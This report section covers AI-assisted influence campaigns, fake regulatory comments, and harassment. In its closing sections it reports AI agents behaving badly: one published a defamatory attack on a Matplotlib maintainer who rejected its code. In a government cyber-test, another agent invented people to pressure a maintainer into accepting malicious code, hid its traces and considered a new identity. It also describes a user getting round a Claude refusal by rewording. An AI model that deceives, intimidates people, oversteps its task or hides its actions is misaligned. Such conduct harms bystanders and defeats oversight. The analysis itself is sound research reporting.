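OpenAI has described a wider range of clients and sponsors, but the models mostly did similar work. The first three operations below come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The fourth comes from *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), its June report on the contractor for Chinese provincial governments, and the fifth comes from its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

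| Operation | What ChatGPT did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign for an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Wrote news articles and comments on them | Set a quota of 20 posts a day for each account and demanded daily reports |
| Content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network | Wrote batches of comments and edited sales proposals | Planned campaigns in Africa, one with a budget of up to $600,000 a year |
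| Chinese police's "cyber special operations" | Edited progress reports | Ran thousands of fake accounts with hundreds of staff |
| Chinese contractor's campaign against US data centres | Wrote comments, drew comic strips and supplied code to automate logins | Chose the topics and planned how to test them |
| International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank promoted from Russia | Wrote posts and replies advertising the institute | Filled its website with other people's research |

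A commercial operator in Pakistan handled part of the Argentine campaign, which set up Facebook pages posing as local news outlets, then used fake accounts to comment on the articles. The Burke Institute tried harder to look respectable. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked on its website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong people.

The Chinese police case shows that one model's refusal may not stop a campaign. ChatGPT declined to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a report that was clearly about the same campaign. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese models running on the operation's own computers, where no outside company could see the prompts. OpenAI would have more difficulty finding an operation that relied on such models, so its cases may make influence campaigns look less automated than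 they are.

OpenAI also has a stake in the data centre case, since it depends on data centres and benefits if criticism of them looks foreign. It does acknowledge that the operators were exploiting worries Americans already had. The posts linked to genuine news about electricity prices, so the main deception was that the contractor's staff were posing as Americans.

In October 2026, OpenAI exposed an operation that used real people without telling them whom they served. Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America and controlled it through an invented manager. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the local staff apparently did their research in good faith, and that much of what the centre published was their own work. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*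 (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for a superior. An agent could recruit people in the same way, and readers who checked the authors would find that they were real people.

### Simulated campaigns

These cases are little evidence of what agents would do if nobody directed them. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studied this using a simulated version of X with 50 agents. Ten acted as campaign operators, with the task of promoting a political candidate and spreading a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 agents leaned towards the campaign's politics and half leaned against.

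In each round, an agent received up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from randomly chosen others. It could then write, comment, share or follow. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran three simulations under each of three conditions. In the first, the operators' instructions gave the goal but didn't identify their teammates. In the second, the instructions also named the teammates. The third added a private discussion every five rounds, in which each operator proposed three strategies and a separate agent combined the proposals into a plan.

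| Average result | Goal only | Named teammates | Named teammates and joint plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operators' shares that went to other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Overlap in what pairs of operators shared, from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary users' shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
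| Ordinary users' comments per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Telling the operators who their teammates were produced most of the effect of the joint plan. Operators copied messages that had done well for others and explained that sharing a teammate's post would help the campaign. When they made plans, they chose familiar tactics, such as boosting popular posts and repeating the same phrases. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results.

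In the first column, 82% of the operators' shares went to teammates, even though the operators didn't know who their teammates were. If they had picked posts from the other 49 agents at random, the figure would have been about 18%. They probably recognised teammates by the secret hashtag. This suggests that a shared goal and a recognisable slogan are enough for agents to find each other.

It is less clear how much of the extra coordination arose by itself. Orlando and colleagues say that they gave the operators no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but they write in their appendix that the instructions naming the teammates included "explicit instructions for coordination". The operators may therefore have supported each other because they were told to.

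The simulation also can't show how people would respond. Llama 3.3 70B played both the operators and their audience, so the ordinary users' enthusiasm for the hashtag is evidence about how Llama behaves. The simulation didn't include platform staff trying to find and remove the operators either.

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed a larger simulation that follows a campaign through ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results. Three of the researchers also worked on the swarm definition. A manager agent, invisible to the public, reviews progress and sends guidance to the operators. The design's main improvement is that each simulated population is run twice, once with operators and once without, and the change in beliefs without operators is subtracted from the change with them.

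A post has no effect until a simulated person sees it. A language model then judges the post, and the program changes that person's belief, on a scale from 0 to 10, by

persuasiveness × trust in the source × the person's weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence.

The judge estimates how persuasive the post is and which way it pushes, and rates its confidence in that judgement. Seeing the same post again has less effect. The researchers set the update rate beforehand.

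In the main experiments, 1,000 operators tried to influence 10,000 people, and the researchers repeated each comparison 13 times. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by about 0.13 points more than they did without a campaign. A separate campaign to undermine trust in public institutions lowered that trust by an extra 0.34 points.

These numbers depend heavily on the formula. Doubling the update rate would double the effect of any given post, unless the belief had already reached the end of the scale. The formula also seems not to allow for a post backfiring, as when a clumsy advertisement for Russia makes a reader trust Russia less. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real persuasion. The simulation is more useful for tracing which posts reached whom, and for testing how a campaign's structure changes its spread under stated assumptions.

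### Comments to regulators

Manipulation can be both commercial and political when a public body asks for comments on a proposed rule. A company that would lose money under the rule can gain by making ordinary citizens appear to oppose it. Officials may have to consider the comments, and a large number of opposing ones can make the rule look unpopular.

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments it received were fake. Faking them did not require a language model. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that submitted about 8.5 million comments for repeal. Marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters for it, but most of them made up people's consent.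 A college student used software to submit more than 7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

A more recent dispute concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years developing rules that would have put fees on gas water heaters and furnaces to encourage people to buy electric ones. In June 2025, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against the rules, its board rejected them by seven votes to five. Citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick to deliver the emailed comments. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy.

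Some of the supposed senders may never have agreed to take part. California Environmental Voters' *Advocates call on CA Attorney General LA District Attorney to investigate* reports that when the agency's staff contacted a sample of them, at least three said they had not written to the agency or did not know about the message. The group supported an investigation and reported similar complaints about CiviClick in North Carolina. But an agency spokeswoman told Government Technology that too few people had replied to draw a definite conclusion. The three denials are a reason to investigate, but they don't show whether a few or most of the emails were forged.

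Accounts of the AI's role also differ. KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026) states that AI generated many of the comments, while Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" them. Whether the residents consented matters more than how much the AI wrote. If 20,000 residents approved emails that a model had drafted, the campaign resembled the tenants' union's use of a shared paragraph. If they knew nothing about the emails, somebody impersonated them, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

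Agents would make such impersonation harder to notice. A template campaign produces thousands of similar letters, which officials can group and discount. An agent could give every sender a different reason for objecting, such as the cost of rewiring an old house or a restaurant's dependence on hot water. The operator linked to the Emirates tried something similar on a small scale before the UN Human Rights Council. He had Claude write testimony about Sudan for two named speakers, using the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation, and made sure neither speech mentioned the Emirates.

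Unlike readers of social media, regulators usually get a name and contact details with each comment, so they can ask the people named whether they sent it. But they may learn little if most people don't reply, as the air district found.

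## Whether faked support changes what people think

The argument for alarm about faked support has four steps: agents make convincing posts cheap to produce, the posts reach real people, the people who read them change their minds, and this alters votes, purchases or policy. A campaign wastes its money if any step fails.

The first step mostly holds, although accounts still cost more than text. Every step can hold in shopping, since bought reviews raised sales on Amazon. Politics is harder to influence this way, because people seldom seek out strangers' political opinions the way shoppers seek out reviews.

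### How far the posts travel

Investigators usually describe reach with the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published in 2020. Its six categories track how far material spreads beyond the accounts that planted it, but not how many people believe it. Anthropic gave a category to eight of the nine operations in its September 2026 report:

| Category | What it means | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
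| One | Stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan posts |
| Two | Spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | French fake news network, Malaysian platform, Iranian exile operation |
| Three | Spreads among real communities on several platforms | Iranian state institutions, Bangladeshi fake news, operator linked to the Emirates |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic |
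| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | None |
| Six | Leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no response from real people. The widest reach came through state media, which already had an audience. The Russian operators in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because Radio Lengo Songo broadcast their material every day and local news outlets carried it. In the unrated operation, people used Claude to write for Russian state outlets such as Sputnik and RT. One of their posts had about 2,000 views on Telegram, and other text was broadcast. In both cases, Claude only made the material quicker to write.

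The categories are rough. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. By Nimmo's definitions, that sounds more like Category Two. The low ratings are also partly due to Anthropic banning several operators before they could build an audience.

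Follower and view counts are poor evidence that an operation changed what people think. OpenAI (2025) described an operation called Newstop Africa whose YouTube videos had about 255,000 views, but found no sign that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them. Its main X account had 172 followers. In another operation, OpenAI found an X account with 17,000 followers that had posted for three days in 2014 and then not again until 2024. The operators had probably taken over a stranger's abandoned account along with its followers.

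OpenAI's first reports described similar failures. None of the five operations it exposed in May 2024 scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Chinese contractor's 2026 campaign against data centres did no better, and OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. In October 2026, OpenAI gave a Russian operation a Five and an Iranian one a Four. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that these were OpenAI's first high-impact ratings.

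NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the most successful stunt by the Russian operation with the fake research centre in Latin America. The operatives said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

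This stunt relied little on AI, since posing as an education authority is an old trick. The operatives also took credit, in reports to their superiors, for events they had nothing to do with.

The Iranian operation relied on AI much more. Its operators used ChatGPT to pitch and polish articles by seven invented journalists, and placed almost 100 of them in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years earlier. The writing was good enough to get the articles published, but according to Johnson, they often drew few comments or shares.

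DiResta also distinguishes producing propaganda from changing what people think. Her October 2026 analysis opens with Iranian propagandists using Claude to draft doctrine and a former Sputnik Moldova editor using it to write articles. Such cases are good evidence about production, but they don't show whether the material changed any reader's mind.

A campaign might also succeed by changing what people talk about, without changing anyone's mind. Linvill and his colleagues tested this with 11 false stories that a Russian campaign, Storm-1516, spread about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody on X had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could count posts containing both words and attribute nearly all of them to the story. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) report in *Researchers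 Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that a story made up, on average, 8% of all conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared.

That is a large share, but it includes posts that mocked or corrected the story, because those also mention Cartier. The researchers chose well-documented stories, which probably did better than the campaign's other stories. The campaign also spread them through influencers with real followings, which a new network of fake personas would not have.

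### What a chatbot can do to an opinion

Language models can change people's political opinions in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 19 models and 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original effect.

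Most faked support consists of posts that people read, so another comparison in the study is more relevant. Some participants only read a 200-word message written by a model. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than its written message did, which implies that the message alone moved them about 7 points. However, these participants were paid to read one message about one issue. Someone who saw the same text while scrolling through social media would probably give it less thought.

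Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point with every method the researchers tried. A platform like the Malaysian one may therefore gain less from its millions of voter records than its clients expect, though the records could still help it decide whom to contact.

Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Under the most persuasive conditions, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive.

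Hackenburg and colleagues also took a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop and made it about as persuasive as GPT-4o. The small model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. A campaign could copy the method without an AI company's cooperation, although the second model in this experiment was a version of GPT-4o.

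*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which people talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. The participants included about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before national elections in 2025. In the US, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

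These effects were larger than researchers usually find for political video adverts, and about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the chatbots gave less reliable facts when they argued for right-wing positions.

In both studies, people had agreed to take part in research and to talk to an AI. As Nature Asia (2025) points out about the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. That warning may have made them more resistant, in which case a covert agent could do better. But they had also set time aside for the conversation, and a covert agent has to win that time from someone who could be doing anything else. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain such demanding discussions outside a survey. (Their participants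 did stay for nine minutes on average, when they could have left after two exchanges and still been paid.)

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary users.

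The researchers compared three kinds of reply. For the first, the model saw only the post. For the second, it also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the person's posting history. The third came from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas, so that it would imitate the forum's style. A researcher checked and approved each comment before it was posted. Several comments included invented life stories. One account claimed to be a male rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

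According to the researchers' draft paper, personalised replies earned a delta about 18% of the time, replies based only on the post about 17%, imitative replies 9%, and replies from ordinary users about 3%. Personalisation again made little difference.

The gap between the AI and ordinary users is harder to interpret because the researchers did not randomly assign human commenters to posts. The human average includes people who wrote one quick sentence, while the AI wrote a full argument every time. People who post on this forum have also asked strangers to try to change their views, which few voters do. Still, the posters believed they were arguing with another person and nobody had paid them to read the replies, so the experiment resembles a covert campaign more closely than a survey does.

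The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told their members in April 2025. They objected that it had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, manipulated people who had come to talk to other people, and profiled them without permission. The researchers replied that the question was important and that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic. The university's ethics commission issued a warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The only source for the result is therefore a draft, and other researchers cannot check its data.

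### Why the number of speakers matters

Unlike a chatbot that persuades people with better arguments, a swarm makes an argument seem to have more supporters, which can persuade people even if the argument is poor.

Counting supporters is often sensible. Suppose you are deciding whether a restaurant is good, and a stranger is twice as likely to praise it if it is. One stranger's praise should double the odds that you give it. Five strangers who ate there separately should multiply the odds by

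2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32.

If one person wrote all five comments, they are no stronger evidence than one comment, so you should only double the odds. A reader who can't tell that the accounts are connected will overestimate the evidence sixteenfold, even if they reason correctly.

People also follow a majority for reasons unrelated to evidence. Someone who opposes a new shopping centre may keep quiet if every neighbour online seems to want it, and their silence makes the support look even stronger. Ranking systems add to this by showing popular posts to more people.

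Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested whether a single false vote could start such a process. They worked with a news website where users voted comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments to receive one false upvote, one false downvote or no false vote as soon as they appeared. The random assignment meant that the groups did not differ systematically in quality.

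The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to vote for it than the first person to see an untouched one. The falsely upvoted comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them with upvotes. False upvotes raised ratings in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in several other categories, such as economics and general news.

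The experiment is strong evidence that a tiny amount of fake approval can attract real approval. But clicking an arrow takes almost no effort, and a person may do it without changing their view of the subject. The experiment also added its one vote at the start, before a comment had any others. A thousand fake accounts joining a years-old argument may each have less influence.

### From opinions to votes and decisions

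The evidence is weakest on what people do afterwards. The election experiments asked participants how they intended to vote but did not observe how they voted. A study of a campaign from before language models also suggests caution. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) examined the Twitter feeds of nearly 1,500 Americans for posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts during the 2016 election. They found that 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that the most exposed were strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

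A rough calculation illustrates how much the effect depends on reach. In an electorate of one million, an agent that drew 1% of voters, all supporters of the other side, into a serious conversation would reach 10,000 people. If it moved their voting intentions by 10 points, as in Canada and Poland, about 1,000 would switch. If a third of the effect lasted until polling day a month later, that number would fall to about 330. That could decide a council seat but rarely a national election, and every assumption here is generous. An operation in Category One or Two on the Breakout Scale would have far fewer than 10,000 such conversations.

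Officials can be an easier target, because a campaign only has to convince them that the public holds a particular opinion. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that changing the conversation can mislead policymakers about what people believe. Los Angeles's air quality board rejected its clean-heating rules by seven votes to five, so two members who misjudged public opinion could have changed the result. Nobody has shown that any member misjudged it, and the board also heard from genuine opponents.

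### Whether the threat is overstated

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made an early and influential sceptical case. They argued that producing more false stories would achieve little, because such stories were already plentiful and demand limits their readership. Most people see few of them, and a small group seeks them out. They argued that making the stories more convincing would not help much either, because propagandists could already do so and mostly had no need to. They also thought the evidence that tailored messages work was weak.

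Much of this has proved correct. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a report by a company that investigates influence campaigns, notes that researchers predicted in 2023 that generative AI would lead to more operators and more outsourcing. The commercial networks in France, Turkey and Kenya fit that prediction, but none rose above Category Two. The 2025 experiments also support the sceptics' doubts about tailoring.

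Their argument is less convincing about conversation. Simon and his colleagues were mainly concerned with content that people read or watch, but a model was more persuasive when it answered people's objections than when they read a message it had written. The argument about demand also doesn't rule out an effect from swarms, because readers who don't want propaganda may still take notice when other members of their gardening forum seem to agree about something. The Iranian operation is a counterexample on quality, since better writing apparently got it into outlets that would otherwise have turned it away.

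A different reply is that sceptics are looking for the wrong kind of harm. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) argues that AI is producing a crisis of authenticity and trust. If so, the damage can grow even when no single post changes anyone's mind. *War on Minds* also notes that language models occasionally link directly to websites and posts that belong to foreign influence operations.

That gives material with few readers another way to reach people. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it. A voter may trust a claim more from an assistant than from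 an unknown account. The Breakout Scale could also miss this kind of spread, because investigators can count shares and news reports but can't see people's private conversations with assistants. The French network's articles had hardly any visible audience, but an assistant might still find them through a search engine.

The claim about lost trust is plausible but harder to test, because people distrust the media and each other for many reasons. The review experiment by Meng and colleagues offers a little evidence. Its participants, who knew that some reviews were fake, rejected about a third of the genuine ones. If people treat political comments the same way, residents with real complaints will find it harder to be taken seriously. Warnings about bots can add to that suspicion, so exaggerating the threat can cause some of the same harm as the campaigns.

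## Harassing opponents

Harassment can succeed even if only the target or the target's employer reads the messages, whereas faked public support has to reach many strangers to achieve anything.

### What the law counts as harassment

Harassment usually has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday speech, where it can mean almost any burst of hostility. In England, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires a course of conduct towards a person on at least two occasions, by someone who knew or should have known that it amounted to harassment. Alarm or distress can be enough, although courts expect something worse than rudeness. The US federal stalking law also requires at least two acts, and an intent to harass, intimidate or injure. The acts must put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or be likely to cause substantial emotional distress.

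Defamation law protects reputation, and a single publication is enough for a claim. In the US, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at least careless about whether it was true, and damaged their reputation. Public figures have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. English law requires serious harm to the claimant's reputation but leaves the defendant to prove that the statement was true. Both systems broadly protect honest opinion.

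Intimidation has no single legal definition, but it usually involves a threat. Threatening violence is a crime, and so is blackmail, which is demanding something by threatening, for instance, to reveal a secret.

A customer of the bakery from the first section can lawfully write that its cakes are the worst in town and its owner should be ashamed. Falsely writing that the owner was convicted of poisoning people is probably defamation. Sending the owner forty messages after being told to stop could be harassment even if every message is true, and promising to burn the shop down is a threat.

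### What agents add

The time it took to find damaging material on a critic used to protect people too obscure to be worth the effort. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit that monitored religious groups, work that had once needed many teams of analysts. A single office now used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month. The office used templates to request each target's scandals and "grab handles", meaning leverage. The targets included private citizens as well as Catholic cardinals.

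A person who sends a stranger abuse every night may eventually lose interest, but an agent scheduled to do the same will continue even after whoever set it up has forgotten about it.

The biggest change agents bring to harassment may be that one person can look like many. Suppose a man has an agent run fifty accounts, each of which sends a journalist one hostile message. The messages appear to come from fifty people, and no single account seems to be harassing her. Legally, the fifty messages could be a single course of conduct by one man, but she can't show that without finding out who runs the accounts. Fifty real readers who each sent an angry message about the same article would fill her inbox in much the same way, and they would be within their rights.

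Little public evidence shows how often private individuals use agents like this. A commenter on The Shamblog said she deleted a social media page after a stalker programmed 300 bots to send insults containing her personal information. Nobody has verified the story, and the bots may have been simple scripts.

### Targets chosen by governments and their contractors

The best-documented cases of AI used against named opponents are political. The table lists cases from Anthropic's September report in which operators chose the targets themselves. UN special rapporteurs are independent experts who investigate human rights for the United Nations. In mass reporting, many accounts complain to a platform about the same person to get that person's posts removed or account suspended.

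| Operator | Target | What Claude helped with | Whether it was carried out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | 18 members of the European Parliament, and prominent journalists | Detailed personal files | Files compiled, delivery unconfirmed |
| The same operator | UN special rapporteurs who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan | Dossiers to use against them | Dossiers compiled, delivery unconfirmed |
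| Operator aligned with the Chinese government | Journalists from the Uyghur diaspora, especially at the Uyghur Post | A plan for mass reporting, bot activity and claims that they were a foreign front | Planned, with no evidence of execution |
| Malaysian election platform | An opposition politician and civil society groups | Dossiers of invented allegations | Dossiers written, circulation unknown |
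| Iranian security unit | Telegram users | A bot for mass reporting | Bot built, number of people reported unknown |
| Iranian state propaganda institutions | The news outlet Nawapress | Material for an attack | Posted on Threads |

Lobbyists and newspapers also keep files on politicians, so keeping one is not in itself harassment. The dossiers on the rapporteurs look more sinister because the rapporteurs' job was to investigate the operator's own government. Still, an unused dossier harms nobody, and Anthropic saw a public attack only in the last case in the table. Anthropic can see an operator prepare material but usually can't see what happens to it afterwards, so some of the other plans may have gone ahead without its knowledge.

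Claude refused some of the most dangerous requests. The Russian operators in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When it declined, they attributed the claims to anonymous sources. In another case, a user Anthropic linked to a Chinese police academy got past a refusal by rewording the request. Claude then produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring of their movements. Anthropic does not report what happened to them.

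In all these cases, a person picked a target to discredit, silence or watch. Where an agent was involved, it only made this easier. It is much harder to say who, if anyone, wanted to harm the most famous victim of an AI agent.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he received a proposed code change on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It came from the account of "MJ Rathbun", the OpenClaw agent described in the first section. Willison (2026) notes that the change responded to a task labelled "Good first issue", which asked for a minor speed improvement.

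Shambaugh had found the possible improvement and written up the task himself, which took longer than making the change would have. He had left it for a beginner to learn from. Matplotlib also required every contribution to involve a human who understood the code, so he closed the request.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had just published. The post, about 1,100 words long, attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice. The agent had looked into his past work on the project, and its posts included obvious factual errors. Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. The maintainers eventually decided the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, whoever wrote it.

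Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked to the agent's post instead of his own account or the original discussion. The estimate is his impression, not a survey result, but it suggests that the attack persuaded some people who saw it first.

The news website Ars Technica then published quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He guessed that a chatbot had invented them because it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI tools. Ars Technica admitted that they came from AI and withdrew the article, and its reporter apologised. One AI system had already made false statements about Shambaugh, and now a publication that people trusted had printed false quotations from another. Readers knew that Ars Technica was responsible for the quotations, and it had a reputation to protect, but nobody had yet admitted to running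 the agent.

Shambaugh calls the agent's post defamatory. An accusation of prejudice is often an opinion, so the post's invented details would probably be a stronger basis for a defamation claim, if they harmed his reputation. Harassment is harder to argue because one blog post is unlikely to count as a course of conduct. Trying to shame someone into accepting code is also not a threat of violence.

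### What the operator said

The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Besides fixing bugs, the agent had to blog often about its work, because the operator found reading the blog easier than receiving messages.

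When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional".

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's persona. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, push back when necessary and not let humans or AI bully it. One line read "Don't stand down". The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

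Nothing in the file told the agent to attack anyone, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was. People who want a model to behave badly often need elaborate tricks to get past its safeguards, but this file described a combative character in plain English. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. The operator said that the agent had spent time early on using Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

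### How autonomous the attack was

Shambaugh gave his own odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds |
| --- | --- |
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator ordering or approving it | 75% |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it and approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote it while posing as an agent, or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% |

Under the first explanation, he could not tell whether the operator had written a combative persona for the agent or the agent had given itself one by editing itself. He thought a mixture of the two was most likely.

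The best evidence that an agent did the work is its activity record. According to The Shamblog, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. The agent researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have by hand. Its posts also had many of the habits of AI-written text, while the operator's statement rambled and contained spelling mistakes.

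This makes the third explanation unlikely but is weak evidence against the second, because the operator could have sent a one-line order at any time and the agent would have carried it out just as quickly. The main evidence against an order is the denial of the operator, who has an obvious reason to deny giving one. Shambaugh adds that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. But nobody except the operator has seen the operator's messages to the agent, and the persona file could be incomplete or invented. One of Shambaugh's readers argued that the attack differed too much from the agent's other posts to have been its own idea.

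The attack may also have had a financial motive. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story began to spread, but Shambaugh suspects it was opportunists who had nothing to do with the attack.

Shambaugh's figures put the chance that a person wanted him attacked at about one in four. He argues that whether someone did matters less than people think, because either an agent attacked someone who got in its way or a person has shown how easy it is to make one do so. His warning is fair, since both are dangerous, but the remedies differ. An operator who wanted the attack could order another, whereas a careless one might have prevented it by requiring approval before the agent published anything about a named person.

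### Invented people in a government test

In July 2026, another agent put pressure on a software maintainer, and this time the organisation running it certainly did not want the maintainer harmed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well seven models could hack simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

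In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of noticing and has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

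AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some runs without this error. Customers cannot buy the models in this configuration, so the incident provides little evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

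Even the rate within the test is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. But the nine runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public for others to use, and later agents found them.

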